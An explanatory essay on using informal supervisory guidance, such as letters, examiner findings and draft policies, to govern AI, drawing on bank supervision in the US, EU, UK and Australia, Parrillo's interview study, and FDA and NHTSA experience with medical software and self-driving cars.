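# Informal supervisory guidance as a way to govern fast-moving AI

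## What is informal supervisory guidance, and how does it differ from a rule?

Informal supervisory guidance is advice or instruction that a public authority gives firms without making new law. It can be a letter to chief executives, a published guide, a list of questions and answers, or a remark in a meeting. Banks and insurers know it well because they have supervisors, which examine individual firms continuously, while other authorities only write rules or prosecute breaches. In 2026, several financial supervisors used such letters to tell firms what to do about AI.

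A rule is a binding regulation that a public body makes through a formal procedure and can enforce directly. Guidance is a published statement of what an authority expects or how it interprets the law, and it is not binding in itself. But most supervisory guidance is based on an underlying duty, meaning a binding law or licence condition that the authority can enforce whatever the status of the guidance.

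One clear example is the guidance on banks' quantitative models that US bank regulators reissued in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. In a footnote, however, the regulators reserve the power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor control of models. A bank that disregards the guidance is therefore still responsible for its model risk.

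Lawyers class guidance as soft law, meaning norms that aim to steer conduct without legally binding anyone. Soft law also includes industry codes and companies' voluntary commitments. Supervisory guidance differs from these because the supervisor issuing it usually has binding powers it could use instead.

### From a phone call to a statute

Supervisors have a range of instruments. The table runs from the least formal to the most formal; details vary by country.

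| Instrument | Who issues it | Procedure | If a firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | A supervisor's staff, to one firm | None | No direct penalty, though staff may return with a formal finding |
| Speech | A senior official, to anyone listening | None | No direct penalty |
| Letter to chief executives | A supervisor, to all firms of one kind | Usually no fixed procedure | No penalty for ignoring the letter; the supervisor can enforce the underlying duty |
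| Guidance document | A supervisor or regulator | Public consultation in some countries, optional in others | As for a letter |
| Examiner's finding | Examiners, to one firm, in confidence | Examiners must show their grounds | The firm faces closer scrutiny and perhaps a binding order |
| Binding decision | An authority, to one firm | Grounds and steps that a statute lays down | Fines or loss of licence |
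| Rule | An authority, to every firm in its scope | Published proposal, public comment, final text | Enforcement for breach of the rule |
| Statute | A legislature | A legislative vote | Enforcement by authorities or through the courts |

More of this guidance is given privately than outsiders might think. *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (Parrillo, 2018), submitted to a committee of Congress, describes a former official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission who once spent 30 hours a week on "phone duty", answering firms' questions. The official thought it a poor system. Answers differed between staff members, and firms that never called were at a disadvantage, so the commission moved towards general written guidance. British regulators have long called the private version "individual guidance". The PRA's *SUP 9 Individual guidance*, in a text from 2005, describes it as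 oral or written advice to one firm about its own circumstances, which the regulator does not publish but may later turn into general guidance. Such advice is given through a continuing, mostly confidential exchange known as supervisory dialogue.

An examiner's finding has much more force than a letter, though it can look informal because it reaches the firm in a confidential report. In the United States, the main kind is the matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal instruction to a bank to correct a problem. Two bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Treasury's Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), set limits on MRAs in a joint rule in the Federal Register (2026), which took effect on 2 November 2026. Examiners may issue an MRA for an actual violation of banking law. They may also issue one for a practice that departs from generally accepted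 standards of prudence, if the practice has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them materially or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss.

The bank must then take corrective action. Under the same rule, however, failing to do so is not by itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", the statutory standard that lets regulators issue binding orders and, in more serious cases, impose daily fines. That standard requires harm to be likely, which is a higher bar than the one for an MRA. The OCC's bulletin to the chief executives of national banks, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), explains that weaknesses too small for an MRA become "supervisory observations", and the bank decides whether to act on them.

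### The legal line in the United States

American law separates rules from guidance by procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them before the rule binds, a process called notice and comment. Congress exempted interpretive rules, which give an agency's reading of existing law, and general statements of policy, which tell the public how an agency means to use its discretion. Supervisory guidance counts as a statement of policy. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) cites a federal appeals court's explanation that Congress made the exemption because it thought speed, efficiency and lower cost could sometimes outweigh public participation.

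In theory, as Parrillo describes it, an agency may issue guidance without public debate, provided that it listens to a firm's case for different treatment when it applies the guidance. Parrillo found in 135 interviews for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* that agencies are often less flexible in practice.

On 11 September 2018 the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and the regulators of credit unions and consumer finance explained their joint position in the OCC's *Interagency Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2018). They said that guidance lacks the force of law, that they do not take enforcement action based on it, and that examiners will not criticise a firm for "violating" it. They also said they intended to limit numerical thresholds in guidance and to issue multiple documents on the same topic less often. Examiners could still cite guidance in writing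 as an example of sound conduct.

The statement was itself guidance, so future leadership could drop it. Less than two months later, representatives of the banks petitioned for a rule that would bind the agencies. They also wanted MRAs confined to breaches of law and "demonstrably unsafe or unsound" practices. The agencies agreed to the binding rule but rejected the limit on MRAs, reasoning that examiners should catch deficient practices before they become violations. The Federal Reserve's version, in force since 10 May 2021, makes the statement binding on its board and specifies that the ban on criticism for "non-compliance" with guidance covers MRAs. The OCC adopted a parallel rule.

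One commenter on the 2021 rule wanted a safe harbour that would protect banks from criticism if they adopted the practices described in guidance. The Federal Reserve refused because the examples in guidance are general, banks differ, and guidance binds neither the public nor the agency. A bank can therefore follow the guidance exactly and still receive an MRA. A critic on the other side complained that examiners would struggle to distinguish criticism "on the basis of" guidance, which the rule forbids, from criticism that makes "reference" to it, which the rule allows. The board thought the rule was clear. The critic seems to be right, at least from a bank's perspective, because a finding that quotes the guidance as a model of good practice reads much like a finding that the bank fell short of the guidance.

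By 2026 the OCC and the FDIC had accepted much of what the banks had asked for on matters requiring attention (MRAs). The Federal Reserve did not join their rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

### Comply or explain in the European Union

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines for national bank supervisors and sometimes for banks themselves. According to *EBA and ESMA Guidelines and Recommendations*, published by Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, the guidelines are meant to make supervision consistent across the European Union. The EBA's founding regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) requires both authorities and firms to "make every effort to comply" with them, which is stronger wording than American agencies use.

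Under a mechanism known as "comply or explain", each national authority must confirm within two months of a guideline's issue that it complies or intends to comply, or else give its reasons. If an authority refuses, the EBA publishes that fact and may also publish the reasons. The duty to explain therefore falls on supervisors, and firms have to report on their own compliance only if a guideline requires it.

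Authorities sometimes refuse to follow guidelines. While the United Kingdom was still inside the EU system, its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) accepted all but one point of the EBA's guidelines on pay, according to the FCA's *Brexit* paper on EU materials. It would not apply the "bonus cap" to every firm that the relevant directive covered. The cap limits variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval.

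The EBA must consult the public on guidelines "where appropriate" and give reasons when it does not. It can also issue binding decisions to individual banks, but these enforce Union law. Ordinarily, the EBA must first send a recommendation to the national authority and then wait for a formal opinion from the European Commission.

### Guidance on top of broad principles: the United Kingdom and Australia

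British and Australian regulators rely on rules that state a broad principle and leave the detail to guidance. The FCA's enforcement guide states that the regulator will not take action against a firm for ignoring its guidance, speeches or generic letters to chief executives if the firm has complied with the FCA's Principles and other rules (FCA, 2025). But the FCA may still use those materials in an enforcement case. They can help to show that a firm could have predicted that its conduct fell below the standard, and they are relevant to the common defence that the regulator is judging past conduct by today's standards.

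Guidance under the UK's financial services statute gives the regulator's views and does not bind the courts, as the FCA's *PERG 1.3 Status of guidance* (2013) acknowledges. But the procedures for issuing guidance and rules differ less in the UK than in America. Under the part of the statute headed *Rules and Guidance* (2020), the FCA must consult on general guidance about its rules much as it would on the rules themselves, unless it thinks the delay would do harm.

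Australia splits financial supervision between two authorities. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. Several Acts of Parliament empower it to issue legally binding "prudential standards" (APRA, 2023). For example, a standard on operational risk that it made in 2023 took effect in July 2025. APRA supplements the standards with practice guides, letters and answers to frequently asked questions. The practice guides "do not themselves create enforceable requirements" (APRA, *Standards and practice guides*).

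The conduct regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), attaches its guidance to the duties of licence holders, such as the duty to provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly" and, for firms outside APRA's remit, to maintain adequate risk management systems. *AFS licensing* (2022) does not prescribe how firms should meet these duties, because the law leaves that decision to them. It defines "we expect" as a description of what ASIC staff look for when they assess compliance, and a firm may comply in some other way. The duties themselves are enforceable. ASIC can suspend or cancel a licence, and for most of the duties a company that falls short risks a penalty of up to 10% of annual turnover, subject to a cap, or more under two alternative formulas.

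### The pacing problem

The main reason to consider governing AI through guidance is that technology changes faster than the rules for it, which is known as the pacing problem. Notice and comment takes time and staff, and a drug company executive told Parrillo that he would rather know what the US drug regulator was thinking than "wait twenty years" for a rule. The Federal Register records a similar argument about finance from an opponent of the 2026 rule on MRAs, who said the 2008 crisis had shown that regulations failed to keep up with banks' products and practices.

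Without guidance, an agency may also have no general policy at all. Parrillo warns that an agency forced to use full rulemaking for everything will decide some matters case by case, so firms will learn what it wanted only after they have invested or it has opened a case against them.

Guidance can also lag behind technology, because an authority that can write it quickly must still work out what to advise. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other systems, with limited human direction) from the April 2026 advice on models because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They left banks to use their general risk management to work out suitable controls.

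### What guidance on AI might govern

A bank may use AI itself, for example to process loan applications, and its supervisor can ask about that use as it can about any other part of the business. The bank is also exposed to AI that others control, such as a supplier's model inside software it buys or a tool used by an attacker. APRA (2026) covered both in its letter on AI, which named Anthropic's Mythos as an example of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that could increase cyber threats. APRA could do this under existing standards that favour no particular technology, and it proposed no additional requirements "at this stage".

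APRA reaches AI developers only indirectly, by expecting banks to secure transparency and audit rights from their AI suppliers. To supervise developers directly, as APRA supervises banks, an authority would need access to the companies and an underlying duty that it could enforce. Success in supervising banks' use of AI would therefore not prove that informal guidance works for AI developers.

Five tests allow a comparison between guidance and rules in each of these settings:

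- Speed: how soon after a problem appears do firms learn what the authority wants?
- Effect: do firms change what they do, beyond their paperwork?
- Legitimacy: did the authority have the legal power to ask, and did the people affected have a say?
- Predictability: can a firm tell in advance what will satisfy the supervisor?
- Accountability: can a court, a legislature or the public make the supervisor answer for its demands?

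## Why do firms follow guidance that does not bind them?

Much of the force of guidance comes from a firm's other dealings with the authority that issued it. A firm that ignores guidance may break no law, but it may still need that authority's approval for its next product and may expect the same inspectors back next year. The best evidence on how this works is a study by Parrillo, a Yale law professor, for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures.

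### The interviews

Parrillo held the 135 interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, without a fixed list of questions. Most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Of the interviewees, 48% worked in industry, 26% were career officials, 19% worked for campaign groups or unions, and the rest fitted none of these categories. Of the 100 people outside the agencies, 58 were former officials. Parrillo started with well-connected contacts of the Administrative Conference, asked them who else knew about guidance, then interviewed those people and asked them for more names.

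The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, but nearly half the interviewees were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Experts on the banking agencies made up at most 11%, or about 15 people.

Earlier legal scholarship relied mainly on court cases, although few disputes about guidance reach a court. The most cited work, a 1992 article by Robert Anthony, argued that agencies often meant to coerce firms through guidance while pretending it was optional. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo agrees that firms often have no practical choice but to follow guidance, but he attributes the pressure mostly to how Congress designed the regulatory schemes, which the officials who write guidance cannot change.

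Edward Rubin, who reviewed the interview study in 2022 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thought it had turned up issues that a survey designer might never have thought to ask about. He also pointed out that the study cannot show how common any practice is, though it is persuasive when several people with decades of experience call a practice widespread.

That account of how the pressure works seems right, but the interviews are weaker evidence of how much firms change. A former Federal Reserve official who advised banks to follow guidance could not tell Parrillo whether they took the advice. Several industry lawyers and executives also said that companies exaggerated the risk of the FDA retaliating against those that challenged it. Still, a company that expects retaliation has a reason to follow guidance, even if its fear is mistaken.

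### Four sources of pressure

Firms follow guidance most closely when they need an agency's permission. Drug companies plan studies and products around FDA guidance because guessing wrong about what the agency wants could waste tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Delay can matter as much as refusal. According to a former EPA official whom Parrillo interviewed, carmakers do whatever the agency's emissions office asks, because they cannot ship a new model until it certifies the car, and a year's wait could put them behind a competitor. A paper mill renewing its air permit can argue harder, since the old permit remains valid until the EPA decides. Pesticide makers follow guidance closely until the EPA registers their product. After that, they can refuse with less risk, because the agency can cancel the registration only through a lengthy proceeding.

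Repeated contact with an agency gives firms another reason to follow its guidance. A firm that an agency monitors continuously, under complicated law, will eventually break some rule. It wants the inspector to treat the breach as an honest mistake, and it can earn that trust by following guidance. Parrillo cites some statistical support from Christopher Decker's study of pollution permits in six states between 1990 and 1998, which found that companies with better enforcement records received their permits faster. However, this result shows the value of a good record, not of following guidance in particular.

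The people in a firm who read guidance are often not lawyers. Federal sentencing guidelines have encouraged companies since 1991 to build compliance programmes, and some large firms have hired hundreds or thousands of compliance officers at a time. These employees want to know what the agency expects, and many care little whether the expectation comes from a rule or from guidance. When a healthcare lawyer lectured to a group of them, they were taken aback by the idea of questioning whether an agency had followed the right procedure. The general counsel of one Fortune 500 company could not remember anyone ever asking whether the company could decline to follow a piece of guidance. Firms like these may treat guidance as binding without ever deciding to.

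The threat of punishment matters too, but its strength varies. A firm weighs the chance that the agency will notice, the chance of losing, the size of the penalty and the cost of defending itself, which can be higher than the cost of losing. In studies of share prices that Parrillo reviews, companies accused of accounting fraud lost far more value than they later paid in penalties and damages, apparently because investors and customers stopped trusting them. Companies accused of pollution suffered no extra loss. A former consumer finance consultant said that fines alone rarely worried large banks. Only four interviewees cited courts' deference to an agency's reading of the law as a reason to follow guidance, although legal scholars argue a great deal about how far that deference should go.

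Firms also follow guidance because they want it. Parrillo guesses that most firms in most industries welcome it most of the time, and the lawyer for the home appliance makers' association said that without it they would be "cast adrift". So widespread compliance does not by itself prove that firms are being coerced.

### Why officials rarely make exceptions

These pressures would matter less if officials readily let firms depart from guidance. Parrillo found some officials who did, but many had good reasons to refuse. A firm that wins an exception gains an advantage over its competitors, who complain or demand the same treatment. Adam Kushner, a former head of civil enforcement at the EPA, used to tell companies that they might think the agency's penalty policy arbitrary, but at least it was equally arbitrary for everyone. Journalists and members of Congress may also suspect favouritism when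 a firm gets an exception.

Exceptions also take time. Staff must check the firm's claims independently, and often need approval from a senior official, who usually has less time and technical knowledge than they do. The Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year whether a piece of land falls under the Clean Water Act, so it reduced its guidance to a checklist. A firm can appeal to a manager, but managers depend on their staff and do not like to overrule them. Some staff do not understand that guidance is optional. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre at the time of the interviews, said she constantly had to correct them.

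In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo favours "principled flexibility", in which agencies explain each exception in writing and then offer it to every firm in the same position. This would answer the charge of favouritism, but it takes money and staff that many agencies lack. The Administrative Conference used the study as the basis for recommendations on good practice.

Sometimes officials refuse simply because they believe the guidance is correct. Parrillo finds this the most troubling reason, since an agency that is sure of its policy and will not reconsider it ought to make a rule and let the public comment. This reason came up in only a minority of the interviews.

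### How bank examination adds to the pressure

Banks face nearly all of these pressures at once. In the typical examination Parrillo's interviewees described, a team visits for perhaps three weeks, reads whatever internal documents it wants and questions any employee it chooses. It then discusses its conclusions with the bank's managers and writes a report. Each agency returns every one to three years, but several agencies may examine the same bank, so a team commonly arrives about once a year. The largest banks have examiners on site all year.

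The report affects a confidential rating that the agency gives the bank. A lower rating can make it harder to get approval for a merger or a new branch, and a bank that did badly in its last examination can expect more frequent ones. If serious problems continue, the agency can impose fines, remove the bank's officers or, as a last resort, revoke its charter.

Agencies also support each other's demands. In one case, a bank disputed changes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wanted. The OCC refused to let the bank grow until it settled with the CFPB, arguing that a dispute over bad consumer practices threatened the bank's soundness.

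In an extreme case that a former CFPB official recalled, an examiner accused a bank of a violation and cited as authority an article the examiner had written for a Federal Reserve magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank did not want a fight with its examiner and let the matter drop. It could have gone to the examiner's superiors, but the official called that "delicate", because an irritated examiner can cause trouble later. The former Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something is "only guidance".

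The former consumer finance consultant thought that a bank would give up a business line worth $10 million or $20 million to avoid antagonising its regulator, but might resist over one worth $100 million. If so, a supervisor could easily persuade banks to document their AI systems, but would find it harder to persuade them to drop a very profitable one.

Parrillo finished interviewing before US bank regulators issued their 2018 statement on the limits of guidance, which the FDIC (2021) and the OCC (2021) later turned into rules. Those rules left examinations, ratings and approvals in place, so banks still had most of their reasons for following guidance.

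### A hypothetical letter about AI inventories

In a hypothetical example, the OCC writes to the chief executives of national banks in early 2027 and asks them to keep an inventory of their AI systems, listing the purpose, supplier and responsible manager of each. No statute or rule requires the inventory.

At one bank, the compliance department adds the inventory to its list of requirements and drafts a paper for the board. The work would occupy two employees for four months. A lawyer adds a note that the letter is not binding. The paper also mentions that examiners will arrive in the autumn and that the bank hopes to buy a smaller competitor, which requires the OCC's approval. Although the bank has no legal duty to list any of its systems, the board agrees to list those used in lending and fraud detection. It leaves out the rest to save money.

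In the autumn, an examiner asks whether the bank has read the letter and can produce the inventory. The bank must let examiners inspect its records, but their power to inspect does not require it to have compiled an inventory. It hands over the partial list and explains the board's decision.

The examiner then discovers that a supplier has added an AI model to the bank's credit-scoring software in a routine update. Nobody at the bank tested the model or added it to the inventory. If the software handles only a few small loans, the missing entry is mainly a documentation problem, which the OCC (2026) now ranks below material financial risk. The examiner may mention it as an observation, and the bank can decide what to do.

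If the software approves a large share of the bank's loans and has been underestimating defaults, the examiner can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA). The examiner would base the MRA on the untested model and the losses it could cause, but might cite the letter as an example of good practice. The OCC still could not penalise the bank merely for failing to fix the problem. *Bank Supervision*, from the think tank American Action Forum, describes MRAs as "nonbinding but influential".

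The law first applies to the AI itself only if the bank's lending amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice, which the bank already had a duty to avoid before the OCC wrote its letter. The law firm Orrick notes in *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) that either actual or likely harm can meet that standard. If the OCC proves a breach, it can issue a binding order, and the bank has a legal duty to keep an inventory only if that order requires one. The bank had already compiled most of its inventory without such an order, because of a board paper that mentioned an examination and a merger.

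### Where the pressure is weak

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has little of this influence over most employers. It approves nothing in advance. Parrillo's interviewees calculated that it had enough inspectors to reach the average employer once every 70 to 140 years, and its fines were often between $3,000 and $5,000. John Newquist, who worked there for 29 years, said the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Others said nobody knew, since no one collected the data. Mining companies, by contrast, saw inspectors from their own safety regulator four times a year and received guidance from them constantly.

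The CFPB has both kinds of relationship. It examines about 150 large banks, which read its guidance and usually act on it. It is also responsible for more than 15,000 other firms, such as payday lenders and debt collectors. These firms do not need a federal regulator's permission to merge or open a branch, and many never see an examiner. A former senior official said they often "hope the agency will never find them".

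Comparisons like these could reflect other differences between the firms, but under the Clean Water Act the force of the same guidance has depended on whether a landowner asks the regulator before building. A landowner who asks the Army Corps of Engineers whether a site needs a permit will get an answer based on the guidance, so in practice the guidance works much like a rule. If the landowner builds without asking, the EPA has to discover the work and prove its case in court, where guidance has at most persuasive weight.

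Guidance is also weak when no clear legal duty lies behind it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought about 25 lawsuits against fraudulent debt-settlement companies, and each time had to prove from scratch that the company's conduct was illegal. Many others carried on until the FTC made a rule that defined the illegal conduct. David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, doubted that guidance could raise standards even among reputable companies, because the FTC could usually win only against those that fell below standards their industry already accepted. That would be a serious handicap with a new technology such as AI, for which an industry may not yet have accepted any standard. Celeste Monforton, a former OSHA analyst, observed that employers tended to ignore workplace safety guidance on subjects that no rule covered, but that when OSHA issued a new rule, some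 demanded guidance on how to comply.

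## What happened when regulators of medical software and self-driving cars relied on guidance?

Some scholars think regulators of a new industry should prefer informal warnings to rules, even though firms have no legal duty to heed the warnings. Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) is the best-known case for this view, and two other American writers on regulation published replies in 2014. Their claims can be checked against the records of the FDA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. Both agencies relied on guidance for years while software changed the products they oversee.

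### The dispute over agency threats

Wu defines a threat as a warning that an agency may act if firms do not change what they are doing or planning. The warning can come in a letter, a speech or a private meeting. Wu excludes documents that only set out policy or express an opinion, so much ordinary guidance would not count as a threat, though a supervisory letter that hints at enforcement would.

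Wu considers an agency facing a new technology it does not yet understand. If the agency makes a rule, it must guess about the future, the rule will probably last a long time, and court challenges may leave firms in doubt for years. If it waits, the industry will settle its habits and business models without any public influence. A threat lets the agency influence the industry early and retreat if it proves wrong. Because the argument depends on uncertainty, Wu accepts that informal methods are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

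One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms". A year later the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In less than a month the company agreed to settle and pay $15,000.

Jerry Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replied that Wu offers a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can open a public inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and later abandon it. US law also allows emergency rules. Brito adds that if an agency knows too little to write a good rule, it can't issue a good threat either. Wu answers that mistakes do less harm when firms can ignore a threat and the agency can withdraw it. But a threat that firms feel free to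 ignore achieves nothing, and Brito suspects that regulators would rather protect their reputations than back down.

Brito's other main objection is that threats escape review. Madison River never admitted wrongdoing or accepted that the FCC had authority over the matter, and courts later found that the FCC lacked the power to impose such requirements. A company that receives an FDA warning letter can hardly challenge it, because neither the agency nor the courts treat the letter as a final decision. Wu lists improper uses of threats, such as getting around limits set by Congress, but Brito points out that nobody would enforce the list.

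Both writers' examples have problems. Wu praised FTC letters warning shops that clothes labelled as bamboo might be rayon, and thought the letters had led to enforcement against manufacturers. Brito found that the FTC had acted against four manufacturers in August 2009, before it wrote to 78 retailers the following January. The retailers therefore had good reason to believe the agency would enforce the law. Brito's main example is the company behind Buckyballs, small magnetic balls sold as a desk toy. Brito says threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove the company out of business. However, the agency was responding to a known danger, because children had been swallowing the magnets and suffering blocked intestines. The case is therefore a poor test of how to regulate a technology that nobody yet understands.

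Nathan Cortez's worry is nearly the opposite of Brito's. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), he argues that a cautious early policy can harden into a weak permanent one, which an agency may not revisit until a tragedy or another large failure forces it to. Agencies afraid of regulating too early could instead experiment with the timing of rules and with other ways of enforcing them. If agencies do use threats, Cortez thinks the threats should be a brief first step towards binding law.

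Moving from threats to rules helps only if the agency has the authority to make the rules. The FCC, Cortez's model, did turn Powell's principles into rules, but not until 2010, six years after his speech. Earlier that year, a federal appeals court had thrown out the FCC's attempt to enforce its policy statement against the cable company Comcast. In 2014, the same court struck down the most important of the new rules.

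If Wu is right, agencies should revise their guidance as they learn more about a technology. Brito's account suggests that firms will give in to demands they cannot contest, while Cortez's suggests that early guidance will remain in place long after the technology has changed.

### Medical software and the draft of 1989

The FDA regulates medical devices, which US law defines broadly enough to include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. It has tried to regulate software since the mid-1980s, according to Reason's *Software Pirates*. In 1987 and again in 1989, the agency drafted a policy on how it would handle computer products. It never finalized the second, known as the Draft Software Policy.

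In March 1996, the Council on Competitiveness, a Washington policy group, reported that FDA policy still rested on the two drafts. According to MDDI's *Roadblocks on the Medical Superhighway?*, the council called the lack of regulations on computer systems for remote medicine a barrier to the systems' spread. The FDA discussed software policy at a public meeting that September but did not withdraw the 1989 draft until January 2005.

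The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that medical software had become so common, varied and complex that the agency's old draft policy no longer covered all the issues. Regulators had decided that a single policy for all medical software was impractical, according to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*. They removed the old draft from the FDA's website. BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'* says this left the industry "somewhat in the dark" about which software the agency regulated.

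Makers of medical software still had to obey the device laws throughout this period. The FDA also formally classified some kinds of software and set binding requirements for them, but it had no current general policy on software. Cortez uses this episode as the main case study and describes the FDA's warnings as stale and counterproductive, and the dates support that description. Wu is right that an agency can withdraw informal guidance, but the FDA took just over 15 years to do so and then had no general replacement.

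A binding rule would not necessarily have worked better. Software would have grown just as much after a 1989 rule, and the FDA would have needed another round of notice and comment to change the rule. If officials could not write one policy that fitted all medical software, they would probably have written a bad rule as well. The better criticism is that nothing obliged the FDA to return to its draft. An expiry date might have forced it to, whether the document was a rule or guidance.

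### Phone apps and software that advises doctors

The FDA's next broad attempt concerned medical apps for phones and tablets. It published draft guidance in July 2011 and a final version in September 2013. The agency divides apps into three groups:

- Medical devices that could endanger a patient if they malfunctioned, which it regulates.
- Apps that may meet the legal definition of a device but pose little risk, against which it does not intend to enforce the law for now.
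- Apps that are not devices at all, such as electronic copies of medical textbooks.

The FDA had reviewed about 100 medical apps by March 2013, and each review took roughly 110 days. Two months later it sent its first letter to an app company, Biosense, whose product used a phone to read urine test strips. The FDA told Biosense that the app was a medical device and needed clearance. The letter was close to one of Wu's threats, but it was based on an existing legal duty.

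Brito's worry applies better to the middle group of apps. The FDA said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against these apps, but strongly recommended that their makers follow its quality regulations. A small developer would have had trouble telling whether this was friendly advice or a warning about future enforcement.

At the same time, politicians were pressing the FDA to regulate less. In 2012, two senators proposed barring it from finishing the app guidance until September 2013. A House committee held three days of hearings in March 2013 and warned the agency against overregulating. So guidance can face political scrutiny even when courts rarely review it, although here the scrutiny mostly favoured the industry.

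The app guidance has proved easier to change than the 1989 draft. The agency updated it in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*. The 2019 update mainly brought the guidance into line with the 21st Century Cures Act, nearly three years after Congress removed some software from the definition of a device in December 2016. The 2022 update made minor changes to reflect a new rule and another guidance document. Wu could cite these revisions as the flexibility that informal methods are supposed to offer, although in 2019 and 2022 the FDA was mostly catching up with decisions made elsewhere.

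Guidance on clinical decision support, software that helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment, took even longer. The FDA had made a draft one of its top priorities for 2015 and 2016, according to MobiHealthNews' *FDA reneged on its promise to take a risk-based approach*. The Cures Act then exempted some of this software, provided doctors could check the basis of its recommendations themselves. The FDA issued a draft in 2017 and a second in September 2019. The law firm WSGR called that history "atypical", because the agency almost always publishes one draft, takes comments and finishes the document.

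The final version came out in September 2022, almost six years after the Act. McCarty (2022) reported in *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* that the lawyer Brad Thompson thought it contradicted Congress's intent. The law firm Cooley (2023) read the new guidance as part of a move towards more oversight of digital health companies.

In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance again, loosening it. The 2022 version had treated software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation as a regulated device. Under the revision, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against some of this software when only one option makes medical sense. A company that had redesigned its product to offer several options, to avoid device regulation under the 2022 version, might have done so for nothing.

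This episode fits Cortez's account less neatly than the 1989 draft does, because the FDA kept working on the policy and had not simply forgotten it. Developers faced a delay and then a change of direction. Wu treats the ability to retreat as an advantage of informal methods, but a retreat can hurt companies that followed the earlier advice.

### Approving changes to AI in advance

A developer may want to retrain a medical AI system on new data every few months, but the FDA's procedures suit products that stay the same once they are on sale. By January 2023 the agency had authorised more than 500 devices involving AI and machine learning, according to Cooley. McCarty (2023) reported in *FDA draft guidance for AI change control shifts workload* that developers of these devices kept returning to the FDA over seemingly modest updates.

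The FDA's answer is a "predetermined change control plan". When a developer first applies to sell a device, it also describes the changes it expects to make later. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model and test each new version, what result the new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. If the FDA reviews and authorises the plan together with the device, the developer can make the listed changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

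Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of eye disease in photographs from one model of camera. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for two more cameras, provided that each new version detects at least as many cases as the original on a fixed set of test images. The company could then release those versions without going back to the FDA, but it would have to go back if it wanted the software to detect a different disease.

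The FDA first proposed change plans for AI in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress wrote them into the device laws in December 2022, through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in March 2023, completed it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In January 2025 it also published a broader draft on how developers should document and monitor AI devices throughout their use.

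Thompson complained to McCarty that the 2023 draft "hugely increases the burden on developers to plan ahead", though McCarty thought many companies might accept that burden to avoid repeated applications. A plan also works only for changes the developer can foresee, so plans may suit a model with one medical task better than a general-purpose AI system, whose developer cannot list everything users will do with it.

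This guidance has a much firmer legal basis than the 1989 draft. The FDA can revise its advice on how to write a plan without waiting for Congress, but the plan itself has legal force. A developer breaks the device laws if it departs from the plan and makes a significant change without new authorisation. The statute came less than four years after the discussion paper. This is close to the sequence Cortez recommends, although Wu could reasonably say that the informal stage gave the agency time to learn.

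In 2017 the FDA began testing a related approach, "precertification", which would let companies with a good record release some software after a lighter review or none. In *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, Cortez saw this as an important shift from examining products to examining firms. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legislation to adopt the approach, since it could not informally replace the approval process that Congress had set.

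### Voluntary safety reports for self-driving cars

NHTSA had less influence over companies than the FDA did because it does not approve vehicles before they go on sale. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Unlike the EPA's emissions office, NHTSA issues no certificate that it could withhold from a self-driving car developer.

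The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, published its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016. The department asked developers to send NHTSA a letter describing how they had dealt with 15 subjects, such as crash protection and cybersecurity. A year later, under a new administration, it cut the list to 12 and invited developers to publish a "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment" instead. It said that developers did not have to submit an assessment or delay testing to prepare one, and that it could not compel them to do so.

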